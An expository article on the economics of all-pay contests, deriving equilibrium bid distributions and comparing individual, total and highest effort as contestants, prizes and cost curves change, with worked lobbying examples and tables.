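# All-pay contests: how effort changes as the number of contestants grows, with one winner or several

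## What an all-pay contest is and what it means to add contestants

In an all-pay contest, the contestants who make the most effort are certain to win the prizes, and no contestant gets back what they put in, win or lose. Economists also call it an all-pay auction, because it works like a sealed-bid auction in which the losers pay their bids too. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, list lobbying, research races, political campaigns and job promotions among the situations economists have modelled this way.

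Adding contestants gives each one a reason to try harder, because winning takes more effort, and a reason to hold back, because any given effort is less likely to win. In theory, some contestants drop out, most try less, and the strongest may try harder. How far each of these happens depends on the number of prizes, how costs rise with effort, and what contestants know about each other.

Suppose a city will grant one licence to run the taxis at its airport, and the licence is worth 100 to whichever firm gets it. Several firms lobby. The firm that spends the most on lobbying gets the licence, and nobody gets a refund. A firm that spends 30 and wins is 70 ahead, and a firm that spends 30 and loses is 30 behind. In general:

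payoff = prize won − effort spent

If several firms tie for the highest effort, the usual assumption is that a random draw among them picks the winner. "Effort" and "bid" mean the same thing here, and it doesn't have to be money. For example, people who queue overnight for a few concert tickets bid hours of their time.

The formula also covers differences in ability, as Baye and colleagues point out. Suppose a firm values the licence at 100 and must pay 2 for every unit of influence. If it wins with influence x, its payoff is 100 − 2x. Halving all its payoffs turns this into 50 − x, the payoff of a firm that values the licence at 50 and pays 1 per unit. The two firms face the same choice, so a contestant may be "stronger" because it values the prize more or because it spends less per unit of effort.

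Subtracting effort one for one assumes linear costs, so each further unit of effort costs the same as the one before. Costs are convex if each further unit costs more and concave if it costs less. The basic model also assumes contestants are risk-neutral, so a 50 percent chance of 100 is worth 50 to them.

*Caps on Political Lobbying* points out that even a benevolent politician may give a favour to the biggest spender. If the politician cannot see how much each lobbyist values the favour, spending is a useful guide, because lobbyists who value it more spend more on average.

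In many other contests, luck also affects who wins. In the lottery model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, a firm that spends 60 against a rival's 40 has a 60 percent chance of winning. In an all-pay contest, that firm would win for certain, even if it spent only 41.

### Why no fixed bid can be an equilibrium

A set of strategies, one for each contestant, is an equilibrium if no contestant can gain by changing only their own. An all-pay contest has no equilibrium in which every contestant makes a fixed bid. Hillman and Samet (1987) prove this for any number of contestants in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, and an example with two firms shows why. Suppose firms A and B each value the licence at 100.

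- A spends 30 and B spends 40. A loses for certain and would do better to spend nothing.
- A spends nothing and B spends 40. B wins, but would also have won with 1, so B should cut its bid.
- Both spend 40. Each has an even chance of the licence and expects 50 − 40 = 10. By spending 41 either firm would win outright and keep 59.
- Both spend nothing. Either firm could have the licence for 1.

There are no other kinds of case. Ties at very high bids are also unstable. If both firms spend 100, each expects to lose 50 and would do better by spending nothing.

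A rival who foresees a fixed bid can beat it by bidding slightly more. If the bid is too high to be worth beating, the rival can withdraw, and the bidder will have spent more than necessary. Contestants therefore have to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy draws the effort at random from a chosen distribution. For example, a firm that is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 60 is using a mixed strategy, though not necessarily a good one.

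In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, every amount that a contestant sometimes spends must bring the same expected payoff, and no other amount may bring more. If spending 20 brought a higher expected payoff than spending 50, the contestant would stop spending 50. Each firm must therefore randomize so that its rival is indifferent among the amounts the rival sometimes spends. A higher bid gives the rival a better chance of winning, but the improvement is worth exactly what it costs. A mixed strategy may also put some probability on zero effort. Choosing zero, whether always or only some of the time, counts as dropping out.

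Hillman and Samet defend the assumption that contestants such as lobbyists choose their spending at random. They argue that equally placed contestants who follow the same random strategy will still spend different amounts, so an observer should expect scattered bids. They cite a 1982 survey which reported that in experiments with this rule "the results have been all over the board". This is weak support, because confused subjects would also scatter their bids. Since spending is random, a model's prediction that effort falls refers to expected effort, the average over many draws, and a single contest can easily show the opposite.

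### Where the model came from

The all-pay contest grew out of an argument about the cost of monopoly. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls that statistical studies from the 1950s onwards put the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07 percent of national product or less, which seemed absurdly small to economists who had long denounced monopolies. In 1967, Tullock published his explanation, which was that firms spend money to obtain and keep their privileges, and the studies had left this spending out. For example, a firm that spends 99 to secure a monopoly profit of 100 shows a profit of only 1.

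Anne Krueger named this activity "rent seeking" in 1974. A rent here is a privileged benefit that a competitive market would not provide, such as a protected monopoly or an import licence. In *Rent Seeking*, Hillman and Long (2017) trace the theory of contests to Tullock's 1980 lottery model.

The first writers on rent seeking assumed that competitors together spend the full value of the prize. This is plausible if anyone can join the contest, but much less obvious if only two or three firms have the connections to lobby. Hillman and Samet studied the all-pay contest to settle that case. They found that two equally placed firms together spend as much, on average, as any larger number would.

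Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, then let contestants value the prize differently and found that those with low valuations tend to stay out, which would explain why so few lobbyists are active and spend so little relative to what is at stake. In 1996, Baye and colleagues worked out the complete set of equilibria, which is much larger than Hillman and Samet had believed. There are infinitely many equilibria when three or more contestants share the highest valuation.

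### One winner or several

An all-pay contest has n contestants, m prizes, and a total prize budget of V. If m = 1, the contestant with the highest effort receives the whole budget, and the contest is winner-take-all. If two or more contestants receive prizes, it is a multiple-winner contest.

The prizes in a multiple-winner contest may be equal. The city could split the airport business into four licences worth 25 each and give them to the four firms that spend the most. If each of the m prizes is worth R, their total value is V = mR, here 100 = 4 × 25. To win a licence, a firm has to outspend all but three of its rivals, so the bid to beat is the fourth-highest of their bids. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) analyses a general version of this case, in which n contestants compete for m identical prizes and their costs of effort may differ in almost any way.

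Prizes may also fall with rank, say 50 for the highest effort, 30 for the second and 20 for the third. Such contests are common in sport and in sales departments. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* stresses how much harder they are to analyse than contests with a single prize or several identical ones. A contestant must consider the chance of finishing in each place, not just the chance of finishing among the winners, and a weaker contestant may do best to aim for second.

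### Ways a contest can grow

"Adding contestants" is ambiguous because the number of prizes and the budget may or may not change too. If the number of prizes, m, stays fixed, the share of winners, m/n, falls as the number of contestants, n, grows. If the share stays fixed, m has to rise with n. In either case, the budget V can stay fixed or grow in proportion to n.

Take two contestants who compete for one prize of 100, and let the contest grow to twenty contestants:

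| Number of prizes | Budget | Prizes for 20 contestants | Share of winners | Budget per contestant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Constant | 1 prize of 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Fixed | Grows in step | 1 prize of 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Grows in step | Constant | 10 prizes of 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Grows in step | Grows in step | 10 prizes of 100 | 50% | 50 |

All four happen in practice. The first happens when more firms lobby for the same licence. The second happens when more players enter a winner-take-all poker tournament that pays out its entry fees. The third happens when a company hires more staff but still divides the same bonus pool equally among the better-performing half. Grading on a curve, where the top half of the class gets an A however large the class is, comes close to the fourth.

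With linear costs, average effort in equilibrium can be at most V/n, the amount in the last column. A contestant can always guarantee a payoff of zero by dropping out, so nobody expects to lose money in equilibrium, and all contestants together cannot expect to spend more than the prizes are worth. Hillman and Long state the same limit for rent seeking, that without some emotional or irrational element, the resources spent do not exceed the value of the rent. In the first and third rows, the limit on average effort drops from 50 to 5 as the contest grows. If average effort falls there, at least part of the reason is that the same prize money is spread over ten times as many people, so the fall is poor evidence that rivalry itself discourages anyone. In the fourth row, the share of winners and the prize money per contestant both stay the same, so any change in effort must come from the size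 of the contest itself.

Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Winning ways*. They use "entry" for when newcomers join and the number of winners stays the same, and "scaling" for when a contest with two players and one winner becomes one with twenty players and ten winners, each of whom gains as much as before. Their model is about risk rather than effort. Contestants have a fixed average performance and choose only how widely it varies. The theory predicts that both entry and scaling make performance more dispersed. In their laboratory experiment, entry did so, but they found no evidence that scaling did.

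Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, distinguish between scaling up a contest, adding contestants, and making the prizes more unequal. They find that each change discourages effort if contestants are equally strong and costs are convex.

### Individual, total and highest effort

A claim that effort falls is incomplete without specifying which measure of effort is meant. Individual effort is the average per contestant, total effort is the sum over all contestants, and highest effort is the largest single bid. Suppose two firms spend 60 and 40 on lobbying, and after a third joins, the three spend 70, 30 and 20. (The numbers are invented and do not come from an equilibrium.) Individual effort fell from 50 to 40, but total effort rose from 100 to 120 and highest effort rose from 60 to 70.

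Which of these measures matters depends on who is using them. An economist who counts lobbying as waste cares about total effort, as does an official who keeps the money. A company that runs a design competition and will build only the best entry cares about the highest effort. A teacher presumably cares about each student's effort, and perhaps most about that of the weaker students, which none of the three measures shows.

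Hillman and Samet's result for equally placed firms shows that total and individual effort can respond differently to new contestants. Total effort equals V on average whatever the number of contestants, n, so individual effort averages V/n and falls with every newcomer. Siegel gives an example with unequal firms, in which a third firm joins two that are competing for a monopoly. Because the third firm starts with a good reputation, a little influence costs it very little, but a lot of influence costs it more than it costs the others. All three firms lobby in equilibrium. The newcomer changes what individual firms spend, but expected total spending and every firm's expected payoff do not change.

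Individual effort can also mislead because the average includes contestants who drop out. If ten firms each spend 10 and ten more register but spend nothing, individual effort falls from 10 to 5, although the original firms spend the same as before. Studies that count only active contestants would report no change.

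## Equally strong contestants with one prize or several

Suppose that all contestants are risk-neutral, value the prize equally, have the same linear cost of effort, and know this about one another. A few lines of algebra then give the whole distribution of bids for any number of contestants and prizes, though real contestants are rarely so alike.

### Deriving the bids for one prize

Suppose n firms compete for one licence worth V and all use the same mixed strategy. F(b) is the probability that a firm spends b or less. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Designing all-pay auctions using deep learning and multi-agent simulation*, derive F to check their simulated bidders against it.

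Bids must spread smoothly over a range of amounts, with no positive probability on any single amount. If every firm sometimes spent exactly 20, several firms would sometimes tie, and a firm that spent 20.01 instead would win those ties for almost no extra money.

The range must start at zero. A firm that makes the lowest bid in the range loses for certain, so if that bid were above zero, the firm would do better to spend nothing. A bid of zero has a payoff of zero. Since every amount that a firm sometimes spends must bring the same expected payoff, that payoff is always zero.

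A firm that spends b wins if all n − 1 rivals spend less, which happens with probability F(b)^(n−1). Its expected payoff is therefore

V × F(b)^(n−1) − b = 0

and solving for F gives

F(b) = (b/V)^(1/(n−1)), for b between 0 and V.

If V = 100, a firm that spends 30 must win 30 percent of the time for its expected payoff to be zero, however many rivals it has. With one rival, the probability that the rival spends less than 30 must therefore be 30 percent. With two rivals, the probability that both spend less than 30 must be 30 percent, so each does so with probability of about 55 percent (0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.30). With nine rivals, the probability for each rises to about 87 percent. Each firm therefore spends less on average as the number of contestants grows.

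In this equilibrium, the highest rival bid, which is the bid a firm has to beat, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and V for every n. Adding a contestant does not change the competition each firm faces, because each rival bids just enough less to offset the larger number of rivals.

### What two, three and ten contestants bid

Averages are easiest to work out from percentiles. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen bid falls below a given bid, so that q = 0.5 marks the median. Turning the formula for F around, the bid at percentile q is

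b(q) = V × q^(n−1).

A contestant can carry out the mixed strategy by drawing q uniformly between 0 and 1 and bidding b(q) = V × q^(n−1). The mean bid is V/n, so n contestants together spend V on average. The highest of n draws has density n × q^(n−1). Multiplying this by the bid and integrating gives an expected highest bid of nV/(2n − 1).

| | 2 contestants | 3 contestants | 10 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
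| Mean bid | 0.5V | 0.33V | 0.1V |
| Median bid | 0.5V | 0.25V | about 0.002V |
| Chance of bidding under 1% of V | 1% | 10% | about 60% |
| Expected number of bids above 1% of V | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Expected highest bid | 0.67V | 0.60V | 0.53V |
| Expected total | V | V | V |

With two contestants, each is equally likely to bid any amount from zero to the value of the prize, V. With ten, the mean bid is a fifth as large, but the median is about 250 times smaller, because most contestants bid very little and a few bid much more. About six of the ten bid under 1 percent of V, and together they contribute less than 1 percent of total effort. However many contestants there are, the expected number of bids above 1 percent of V stays below five.

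Strictly speaking, these contestants make near-zero efforts rather than drop out, because the probability of bidding exactly zero is zero. An observer might not see the difference, and it would disappear if the smallest possible effort were, say, a day spent on an application form. Every contestant uses the same strategy, so one who barely tries in this contest may bid 90 percent of V in the next.

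Total effort equals V only on average. With a prize of 100, the standard deviation of the total is about 41 for two contestants and about 65 for ten. Adding contestants makes the total less predictable because it depends on the few who happen to bid high.

The highest bid falls much more slowly than the mean, from 0.67V with two contestants towards a limit of 0.5V. If an organiser can use only the best entry, all the other effort is wasted. Gemp and colleagues measure this waste as total effort minus highest effort. It is a third of the prize with two contestants and 47 percent with ten, and it always stays below half.

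### Equilibria in which some contestants stay out

With two contestants, the equilibrium just described is the only one. With three or more there are others, in which identical contestants behave differently.

Suppose three firms could lobby for a licence worth 100. Firm C spends nothing, and A and B bid as if C did not exist, so each is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100. If C spent 40, it would have a 40 percent chance of beating each rival but only a 16 percent chance of beating both, so it would pay 40 for an expected return of 16. Any other bid between 0 and 100 would also cost more than its expected return, so C does best to stay out, and A and B have no reason to change what they do. The same argument holds for any number of idle firms, so ten firms may be eligible for the licence while only two lobby.

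Baye and colleagues describe the cases between this one and the symmetric one. Firm C can choose a threshold and either spend nothing or spend more than the threshold. If the threshold is 25, C stays out half the time and otherwise bids between 25 and 100. A and B bid over the full range and bid below 25 half the time. They spread those low bids evenly between 0 and 25 instead of crowding them near zero, so a low bid by C would lose money on average. For example, a bid of 12.5 would beat each of them with probability 25 percent but both with probability of only about 6 percent, so it would cost about twice its expected winnings. On average, A and B spend 35.4 each and C spends 29.2, for a total of 100.

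Any threshold from 0 to 100 produces an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. At 0, all three firms bid alike, and at 100, C never bids. In larger contests, several contestants can each have a different threshold, but at least two must always bid over the full range. Up to n − 2 contestants can therefore drop out some or all of the time.

Total effort is V in all of these equilibria because every contestant's expected payoff is zero. One contestant always wins V, so if they all expect to break even, their expected efforts must add up to V. Siegel explains why the payoffs are zero. Identical contestants must have equal payoffs, because any contestant A can bid slightly more than the most that another contestant B ever bids. A then beats B for certain and beats everyone else at least as often as B does at B's highest bid. At least one contestant must also have an expected payoff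 of zero, because whoever makes the lowest bids almost never wins with them, and those bids must give the same expected payoff as that contestant's other bids. Since all the payoffs are equal, they must all be zero.

Other measures of effort depend on which equilibrium the contestants are in. If only two of ten firms are active, the expected highest bid is 0.67V, compared with 0.53V if all ten are. Average effort per active firm is 0.5V with two active firms and 0.1V with ten. A study that counts only active firms could therefore find that adding eight firms to a contest between two has no effect, or a large one, and either finding would fit the theory.

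The theory does not explain how identical contestants would decide who stays out. A firm that has always lobbied might continue while others stay out from habit, but strangers in a laboratory have no such history. Allison, Lepore and Shafran (2016), in *Prize Scarcity and Bidding Behavior in All-Pay Contests with Multiple Prizes*, take the symmetric equilibrium as the natural benchmark for their experiments because only one equilibrium is symmetric. From here on, the bid distributions are those of the symmetric equilibrium.

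### Several equal prizes

Now suppose there are m prizes, each worth R, with m smaller than n. A contestant wins a prize by beating at least n − m rivals. For example, if ten firms compete for four licences, a firm must outspend at least six of the other nine to win one.

A bid at percentile q beats any one rival with probability q. The number of rivals it beats therefore follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in n − 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The probability of winning, P(q), is the chance of at least n − m heads:

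P(q) = sum, for k from n − m to n − 1, of C(n−1, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n−1−k)

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n − 1 rivals. The expected payoff is again zero, so the expected winnings at each percentile must equal the bid:

b(q) = R × P(q).

With one prize this reduces to V × q^(n−1), as before. Bids now run from 0 to R. The contestants are alike and m of the n win, so each wins with probability m/n and expects winnings of mR/n. Each breaks even on average, so the mean bid is also mR/n. Total effort is therefore mR, the whole budget.

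Take three contestants and a budget of V. A single prize of V gives b(q) = V × q². If the organiser offers two prizes of V/2 instead, a contestant needs to beat only one of two rivals. The chance of failing to beat either is (1 − q)², so

b(q) = (V/2) × [1 − (1 − q)²].

The mean bid is V/3 in both contests, but the bids are distributed differently. With one prize, 32 percent of bids are below a tenth of the prize's value and 5 percent are above nine tenths of it. With two prizes worth V/2 each, 5 percent of bids are below a tenth of a prize's value and 32 percent are above nine tenths of it. The median bid rises from 0.25V to 0.375V, which is three quarters of the value of each of the two prizes.

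When three contestants compete for one prize, each usually loses, so they can break even on average only if their bids are usually low. With two prizes, each usually wins, and breaking even means that bids are usually close to the full value of a prize. More generally, with n contestants, the distribution of bids for m prizes, measured as a fraction of the prize value R, is the mirror image of the distribution for n − m prizes.

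Allison and colleagues designed their experiment around this contrast. Three contestants competed for either one prize of 800 or two prizes of 400. Theory predicts a mean bid of 267 in both contests, but it predicts that only 3 percent of bids will be within 5 percent of the value of a prize when there is one prize, compared with 22 percent when there are two.

### Prizes that fall with rank

Let the prizes be v₁ for the highest effort, v₂ for the next, and so on down to vₙ for the last, with no prize larger than the one above it and vₙ = 0. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, explain the formula before they add risk-taking to the model. To finish in place i, a contestant must beat n − i rivals and lose to the other i − 1. For a bid at percentile q, this has probability

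C(n−1, i−1) × q^(n−i) × (1 − q)^(i−1).

Multiplying each prize by the probability of winning it and adding up gives the expected winnings at percentile q, and since contestants break even, this is also the bid:

b(q) = sum, for i from 1 to n, of vᵢ × C(n−1, i−1) × q^(n−i) × (1 − q)^(i−1).

Bids run from 0 to v₁. A single prize and several equal prizes are both special cases. Finding F(b) requires solving the equation for q. Gemp and colleagues point out that, for general prizes, a formula for the solution exists only with up to five contestants, because the equation is a polynomial of degree n − 1. The formula for b(q) is enough for most purposes, since drawing q at random and bidding b(q) reproduces the strategy for any n.

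With three contestants and prizes of 66.7, 33.3 and 0, the formula simplifies to b(q) = 66.7 × q, so contestants are equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 66.7. The table compares these prizes with one prize of 100 and with two of 50.

| Prizes | Mean bid | Median bid | Expected lowest bid | Expected middle bid | Expected highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 33.3 | 25 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
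| 66.7, 33.3, 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 20 | 35 | 45 |

The three bids in each row add up to 100, so the average bid is the same in every row. More equal prizes narrow the gap between the contestants. From the top row to the bottom, the lowest bid doubles and the highest falls by a quarter. A company that wants one excellent design should prefer the top row, and a teacher who worries about the least diligent student should prefer the bottom one.

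When prizes fall in equal steps, bids are spread evenly, however many contestants there are. Suppose ten contestants compete for a total of 100, with prizes falling in steps of 2.22 from 20 for first place to nothing for last. Each rival beaten adds one step to the prize, so a bid at percentile q beats 9q rivals and earns 20q on average. Bids are therefore equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 20, with a mean and median of 10. With a single prize of 100, the mean bid would still be 10, but the median would be 0.2. Most contestants give up in that case because nearly all of them will finish in places that pay nothing, and not because of the large number of contestants by itself.

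Kim and colleagues call the opposite extreme from winner-take-all "punish-the-bottom": everyone except the lowest bidder receives the same prize. With ten contestants and a budget of 100, nine contestants each receive 11.1. About 60 percent of bids are within 1 percent of that amount, and the expected highest bid is also about 11.1, compared with 53 in the winner-take-all contest.

### What happens as the contest grows

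These formulas show how average effort changes in each of the ways a contest can grow. The table shows the earlier example, in which the number of contestants rises from two to twenty.

| Contestants and prizes | Mean bid | Median bid | Expected highest bid | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 contestants, 1 prize of 100 | 50 | 50 | 67 | 100 |
| 20 contestants, 1 prize of 100 | 5 | 0.0002 | 51 | 100 |
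| 20 contestants, 1 prize of 1,000 | 50 | 0.002 | 513 | 1,000 |
| 20 contestants, 10 prizes of 10 | 5 | 5 | almost 10 | 100 |
| 20 contestants, 10 prizes of 100 | 50 | 50 | almost 100 | 1,000 |

In every row, the mean bid equals its upper limit, the prize money per contestant. The mean therefore falls in proportion to 1/n if contestants join while the prizes stay fixed, but it stays constant if the budget grows in proportion to n, even when twenty people compete for one prize. With equally strong contestants and linear costs, rivalry itself does not change average effort. The fall in the second and fourth rows comes only from dividing the same money among more people.

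The mean does not show most of the change in behaviour, though. In the third row it is still 50, as it was with two contestants, but about 70 percent of contestants now bid less than 1 in a contest for 1,000. The typical contestant makes almost no effort, and occasional very large bids keep the mean at 50.

In the last row, half the contestants still win, each prize is still worth 100, and the mean and median bids are still 50, but hardly any bids are near 50. With two contestants, 10 percent of bids are below 10, 10 percent are above 90, and 80 percent are in between. With twenty contestants and ten prizes, 36 percent are below 10 and 36 percent are above 90. With two hundred contestants and a hundred prizes, about 45 percent are below 10 and about 45 percent are above 90.

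As a contest grows with a constant share of winners m/n, a share m/n of the bids gathers near R, the value of a prize, and the rest gather near zero. This happens because chance evens out in a large contest. If half of two hundred contestants win, a bid at the 60th percentile almost certainly wins and a bid at the 40th almost certainly loses, whereas in a contest of two, either bid could easily win or lose. Contestants break even on average, so those who are nearly sure to win must bid nearly R, and those who are nearly sure to lose must bid almost nothing.

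As a contest grows with the same share of winners, bids split only slowly into very low and very high ones. Allison and colleagues also have a treatment in which six contestants compete for two prizes of 800, which doubles the contest with three contestants and one prize. The predicted mean bid is again 267, but the predicted proportion of bids below a tenth of the prize value rises from 32 to 42 percent, and the proportion above nine tenths rises from 5 to 11 percent. In a very large contest, these proportions would be 67 and 33 percent.

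If the number of prizes is fixed at more than one, a growing contest passes from one kind of crowding to the other. Take a city that offers four airport licences worth 25 each:

- With five firms, only one will go without. The mean bid is 20 and the median is 23.4, so the typical firm spends nearly all that a licence is worth.
- With eight firms, half will win. The mean and the median are both 12.5.
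- With twenty firms, the mean is 5 and the median is about 0.06.

As the number of firms rises from five to twenty, mean spending falls by three quarters, but the typical firm's spending falls to almost nothing. If the city kept the money spent on lobbying, its total revenue would stay at 100.

### Why dividing the budget leaves total effort unchanged

In every contest above, total effort equals the budget. The economists Yasar Barut and Dan Kovenock showed in 1998 that, more generally, expected total effort does not depend on how the organiser divides a given budget among the ranks, as long as the contestants are identical, their costs are linear, and the last-ranked contestant gets nothing.

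The contestants all break even on average, so their total expected spending equals the prize budget, however it is divided. *The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2024) shows how individual bids change. Moving money from a lower prize to a higher one reduces the expected winnings from low bids and raises those from high bids, so low bids fall and high bids rise. A contestant chosen at random is equally likely to finish in any place, so the loss from the lower prize and the gain from the higher one cancel out, and the average bid stays the same.

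Kim and colleagues work through the case of three contestants. If the organiser moves 3 from the second prize to the first, the bid at percentile q changes by 3q × (3q − 2). The lower two thirds of bids fall, by at most 1 (at the 33rd percentile), and the upper third rise, by up to 3 at the top. The average bid stays the same.

The rule that newcomers lower average effort assumes that the last contestant gets nothing, and it can fail when everyone wins a prize. Suppose the prizes are 50, 30 and 20. If only three people take part, each is sure of at least 20 without making any effort. They compete only for the extra 30 for first place and the extra 10 for second, and total effort is 40. When a fourth contestant joins, third prize is no longer guaranteed, and total effort rises to 100. Average effort rises from 13.3 to 25. It falls to 20 with a fifth contestant and keeps falling with each one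 after that. In general, total effort with n contestants is the budget minus n times the prize for last place.

The jump is sharpest when prizes are equal. If four firms apply for the city's four licences, none has any reason to lobby, and each keeps its full 25. If a fifth applies, the five spend 100 between them and all expect to gain nothing. This is an extreme case of Siegel's observation that a new contestant never makes existing ones better off. Anyone studying the effect of adding contestants therefore has to check whether contestants already outnumbered prizes.

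The result needs several other assumptions:

- **Equal strength.** Contestants must value the prizes equally and have the same costs. *Allocation of prizes in asymmetric all-pay auctions* considers contestants whose known values differ and finds that dividing the budget into several prizes may then bring more total effort than a single prize.
- **Known strength.** Contestants must also know that they are equally strong. If each knows only its own cost of effort, Baranski and Goel find that even slight uncertainty makes winner-take-all the best division for total effort when costs are linear.
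- **No luck.** The highest efforts must win for certain. If luck affects the ranking, a slightly higher bid no longer secures the better prize, and contestants may not compete their gains away.
- **Risk neutrality.** The argument equates bids with expected winnings. A contestant who dislikes risk would not pay 10 for a 10 percent chance of 100.
- **Linear costs.** Breaking even fixes what contestants pay on average, and only with linear costs does that also fix how much effort they make. With convex costs, total effort depends on how the budget is divided, and Fang and colleagues find that more unequal prizes reduce it.

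## When each further unit of effort costs more

With linear costs, contestants make the same average effort however the organiser divides the prizes. But many kinds of effort get harder as they go on. A student's tenth hour of revision in a day is harder than the first, and a lobbyist calls on the friendliest politicians before the hostile ones. Costs like these are convex. *Turning Up the Heat*, by Fang and colleagues, proves that when equally strong contestants have convex costs, average effort falls if the prizes become more unequal, if new contestants join, or if the numbers of contestants and prizes grow in the same proportion.

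### Why competition lowers effort

The argument is easier to follow in terms of contestants' costs than their effort. Ryvkin and Wu (2026) explain in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* why this is valid. More effort always costs more, so ranking contestants by cost gives the same winners as ranking them by effort. Every contest is linear when measured in costs, so the bid formulas for linear costs still hold, but they now give the cost a contestant bears at each percentile. The contestant's effort is the amount that has that cost.

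In equilibrium, contestants break even, as in the linear case, so each contestant's effort costs V/n on average. This holds however the organiser divides the budget V, provided the contestant who finishes last gets nothing.

Competition does change how widely costs vary around the average. More unequal prizes spread costs out, just as they spread out bids in the linear case. Scaling also spreads costs out, because the formula for costs has the same form as the formula for performance in *Winning ways*, where Fang and colleagues prove that scaling always increases the spread.

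When costs are convex, a contestant whose cost varies more makes less effort on average for the same average cost. Suppose an effort of x costs x². A contestant whose cost is always 0.25 makes an effort of 0.5. A contestant whose cost is 0 half the time and 0.5 the other half has the same average cost, but makes an effort of either 0 or 0.71, which averages only 0.35. The average is lower because each unit of effort added above 0.5 costs more than each unit given up below it.

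If the prizes stay the same, adding a contestant also lowers effort by reducing expected winnings. A contestant at any given percentile has one more rival to beat and so expects to win less, which lowers costs and effort at every percentile. The exception is still contests in which everyone was already sure of a prize.

Effort also becomes more variable as competition increases. In a 2017 abstract of the same work, Fang and colleagues state a stronger version of this result, which implies that an organiser who values effort but dislikes variation in it should also prefer less competition.

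### Winner-take-all with different cost curves

Suppose there is one prize of 1 and an effort of x costs x^k. Costs are convex if k is above 1, linear if k = 1, and concave if k is below 1. A contestant at percentile q wins with probability q^(n−1) and must spend that amount to break even, so

x^k = q^(n−1), which gives x(q) = q^((n−1)/k).

Averaging over all percentiles from 0 to 1 gives

individual effort = k/(n − 1 + k)

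total effort = nk/(n − 1 + k).

The same method as in the linear case gives an expected highest effort of nk/(nk + n − 1). The table compares a convex cost, x², with a concave one, √x.

| Cost and measure of effort | 2 contestants | 3 contestants | 10 contestants | Limit as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x², individual | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 |
| x², total | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| x², highest | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
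| √x, individual | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| √x, total | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| √x, highest | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Adding contestants lowers individual effort and the highest effort for every value of k. Whether k is above or below 1, the contestants' combined cost averages 1. When k is above 1, the first units of effort cost the least, so dividing that combined cost among more people raises total effort, even though each person does less. Total effort falls when k is below 1 (concave costs), because the first units then cost the most.

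Individual effort falls from 0.67 to 0.18 as the contest grows from two contestants to ten, for two reasons. First, the average cost per contestant falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If every contestant always spent exactly the average, effort would fall from 0.71 to 0.32, or by 55 percent. Second, costs become more variable, which brings the fall in effort to 73 percent.

Convex costs make near-zero effort less common. With ten contestants and linear costs, about 60 percent of efforts are below 0.01, compared with about 36 percent when the cost is x². Small efforts cost so little under x² that even a small chance of winning justifies them.

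### Scaling up, and what concave costs reverse

The next table gives the average effort per contestant for the same four ways a contest can grow from two contestants to twenty. An effort of 1 costs 1 in all three columns.

| Contestants and prizes | Cost √x | Cost x | Cost x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 contestants, 1 prize of 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 20 contestants, 1 prize of 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
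| 20 contestants, 1 prize of 10 | 2.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20 contestants, 10 prizes of 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 20 contestants, 10 prizes of 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

In the third row, the prize money per contestant is the same as in the contest of two. With linear costs, average effort does not change, but with a cost of x² it falls by more than half. When costs are convex, adding contestants can therefore reduce average effort even if the prize money per contestant stays the same.

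When the cost is x², pure scaling (the last row) lowers individual effort modestly, from 0.67 to 0.57. Most of the decline comes while the contest is still small. Effort is about 0.52 with two hundred contestants and a hundred prizes, and 0.5 in the limit, because half the contestants make an effort of 1 and the other half make none.

With concave costs, scaling instead raises individual effort, from 0.33 towards the same limit of 0.5. More unequal prizes also raise effort. The second and fourth rows have the same budget and number of contestants, and dividing one prize into ten nearly doubles effort when the cost is x² but cuts it to about a sixth when the cost is √x. Costs might be concave if getting started is the hard part, for example if a firm must learn how a ministry works before it can lobby.

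Even with concave costs, adding contestants without changing the prizes reduces individual effort. Greater variation in costs now produces more effort for the same total cost, but contestants incur lower costs at every percentile, so each exerts less effort.

Some cost curves are convex over one range of effort and concave over another. Kim and colleagues note in a 2023 draft that the best division of the prize budget may then be neither a single prize nor equal prizes for everyone but the last-place contestant.

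### Rewarding everyone but the last

If unequal prizes lower effort, an organiser should make prizes as equal as possible without removing the incentive altogether, which means punish-the-bottom: the same prize for everyone but the last. With ten contestants, a budget of 1 and a cost of x², the main options compare as follows:

| Prizes | Individual effort | Total effort | Expected highest effort |
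|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prize of 1 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 prizes of 0.2 | 0.27 | 2.68 | 0.44 |
| Equal steps from 0.2 down to 0 | 0.30 | 2.98 | 0.43 |
| 9 prizes of 0.11 | 0.31 | 3.13 | 0.33 |

With ten contestants, nine equal prizes produce about 70 percent more effort than winner-take-all. The gap widens as the contest grows. Total effort under winner-take-all never exceeds 2, but a hundred contestants produce about 10 if the organiser gives equal prizes to everyone except the last. Splitting the prize would be a bad mistake under the concave cost √x, because ten contestants would make five times as much effort for a single prize as for nine equal ones.

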